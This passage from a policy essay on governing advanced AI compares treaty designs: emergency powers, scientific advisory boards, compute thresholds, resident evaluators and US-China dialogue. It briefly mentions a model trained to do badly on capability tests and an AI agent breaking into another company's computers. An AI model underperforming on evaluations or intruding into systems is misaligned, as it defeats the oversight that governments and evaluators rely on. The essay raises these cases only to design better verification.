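The Director-General's freedom to act during the thirty days is also uncertain. Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but does not specify whether a member can use it against an emergency change within the thirty days. If so, the Director-General can act only while both governments tolerate the change. The article also does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue the same change on the thirty-first day. Repeated renewals would make this temporary power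 permanent, though either government could respond by refusing to reappoint the Director-General after four years.

Governments could reverse the default, so that an emergency change stays in force unless both members reject it. A member that wanted to hold back its rival could then keep an unnecessary restriction in force on its own. To limit the damage, the agreement could require the technical body to publish new evidence every three months and let the restriction lapse if it did not. The choice depends on whether governments are more afraid of limits that are too loose or too strict. MIRI is more afraid of loose limits, yet its draft lets either member restore the looser limit by refusing the change, presumably because neither the United States nor China would give up its veto.

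### A standing board and the right to raise an alert

Most governments would probably be more willing to accept a technical body that advises than one that decides. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 members serve in a personal capacity and advise the Director-General of the organisation that carries out the treaty's inspections. The Director-General can ask them a question, set up a temporary group with outside specialists, and pass the advice to governments, which do not negotiate its text.

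For AI, the main advantage of a standing board is that it already exists when an emergency begins. Governments took 17 months to set up the UN panel. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, would grow about nineteenfold if it doubled every four months.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has neither an inspection organisation nor a standing scientific board. In 2022 its members agreed to work towards a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology, but they must adopt it by consensus. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (NTI, 2026) calls the speed of scientific change "a defining test" for the treaty. In September 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute was still holding discussions on how scientific advice could strengthen the convention (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the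 Biological Weapons Convention*). Proposals were still under discussion in late November, when *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued that new measures must cover every kind of biological threat, including those that AI makes possible.

The two treaties differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much a scientific board achieves. But the biological treaty shows that a board is hard to add later, when every member can bargain over it. An AI agreement should therefore create its board in the founding text.

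If a board reports to one official, that official can ignore inconvenient advice or keep it from governments. The agreement could require the board to publish its advice when it sends it to the official, with only the secret details removed, and require the official to answer in public.

A board may also miss a danger if it waits for someone to ask about it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the European Commission a "qualified alert" without being asked. The panel can do this if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules. It must give its reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the company and have the model evaluated, but the alert does not oblige it to restrict anything.

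Experts with this right might raise too many alerts, especially if they will be blamed for missing a danger but not for a false alarm. Companies might also feed them complaints about competitors. The duty to give reasons helps, and so would publishing each investigation's findings, because experts who kept raising false alarms would lose their reputation. The Act's requirement that panel members be independent of AI companies creates a problem that is harder to solve. It reduces the danger of capture, but it also means that members may know too little about a model before its release to raise an alert.

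### Limits that governments agree in advance

Governments can also write a numerical threshold into the agreement, so that experts only have to measure whether somebody has exceeded it. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A company may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a smaller model, for instance after an alert from the panel. Exceeding the European threshold therefore leads to closer scrutiny, whereas MIRI's draft bans anyone from exceeding the threshold it sets.

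A fixed limit on computing power soon becomes too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a company just below the limit could train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power when governments set the limit. Governments could instead agree on a formula, as the tuna commission did for bluefin quotas. The limit might fall by two-thirds each year unless the technical body measures slower progress, so a limit of 10²⁴ would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. A government that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the others to change the formula.

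However, progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. A formula based on the yearly average would have missed that jump, which is a good reason to keep emergency powers as well.

Limits that look sensible separately may also leave a gap when combined. MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, from monitoring. At the chip speed the draft assumes, such a cluster would need about two years of continuous work to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations. But the limit for further training of an existing model is only 10²³, which the same cluster could reach in about ten weeks. Real clusters are slower, perhaps by half, but the owner could still pass this limit within five months without any inspector seeing it. Before governments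 adopt such limits, a technical body could test them against simulated companies that try to get around them, much as the tuna scientists tested their formula on simulated fish.

The strongest case against limits on computing power is that it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A limit on measured abilities would be closer to what governments care about, but the tests are unreliable for the newest models, and a company might train a model to do badly on them. Inspectors can at least estimate computing power from the number of chips and how long they have been running.

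### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Outside panels can't find out which tests a company ran, which it stopped halfway and which it never tried, but a resident evaluator who works in the building could. The UN panel could then rely on direct observation for some of what it now has to take on trust.

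An evaluator who depends on a company for a desk, data and perhaps a future job may become reluctant to criticise it. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement after an unwelcome report. An agreement could reduce both risks by letting the panel choose and pay the evaluators, moving them to another company every year or two, and giving them the right to report a serious danger without the company's permission. Companies would especially resist that last right, and any resistance would help governments judge how far to trust the companies' pledges.

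Governments will worry more about spying, especially if the evaluators come from a rival country. MIRI's draft lets technical staff see all the training code and data, but only under supervision and with a record of what they open. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. These rules protect the files, but they cannot stop an inspector from remembering a clever training method. The companies with the most to lose would have good reason to object, so governments might begin with evaluators from neutral countries or with tests that do not reveal how a model works.

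MIRI's draft also allows the technical body to test new models in secret. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the details stay secret unless the Director-General considers their release necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed test of whether a model can help design a virus might itself help somebody design one. But governments outside the council would have to accept restrictions without seeing the evidence, and an error in the tests could last for years, as the mistaken estimate of how many earthquakes could be confused with nuclear tests did after 1959. The technical body could publish its methods, the number of models it tested and any dissent among its staff, and let a second team with security clearance repeat the most important tests.

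### One panel for all countries or a joint American-Chinese group

A panel open to all UN members gives more countries a reason to accept its findings. Chinese institutions have supported this approach, at least on paper. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a framework centred on the UN, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent as well as academics from several countries. The United States is much less willing. President Trump has said that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.)

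A joint group of American and Chinese experts would be smaller than the UN panel and could start sooner. The two countries have most of the known computing power for AI, and their governments could let the group discuss military systems and secret test results, which the UN panel can't do. But other countries might see the group's findings as the product of a private bargain between the two powers. Those countries could also undermine a two-country agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped developing more advanced AI, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

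The experts might also divide along national lines, as the test-ban experts did in 1959. To make this less likely, American and Chinese scientists could start by testing the same publicly available model with the same methods and comparing the results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model. The scientists could then give their methods to the UN panel so that other countries could repeat the tests.

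The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages do not define an incident. A joint expert group could usefully settle whether the term covers a stolen model, a failed safety test or an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers.

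On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the two countries' improved relations.

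The presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent said the next day both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. VOA found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

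By December 2026, the two governments had a dialogue, an agreement to open an incident channel, and an understanding on military AI that rested on Bessent's word. They had not announced a joint expert group. The incident channel resembles one early step in MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty gradually. Later steps include telling each other about major training runs in advance and testing verification methods together, which would require experts from both countries.

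The dialogue's place in the trade talks could help it survive, because both governments want those talks to continue. This link could also make the experts' work depend on tariffs and chip sales, much as an unrelated dispute held up the desertification findings in August. If Washington and Beijing set up an expert group, they could protect it by agreeing at the start on its budget and meeting dates for several years, and by letting its members continue their joint tests when trade talks stop.
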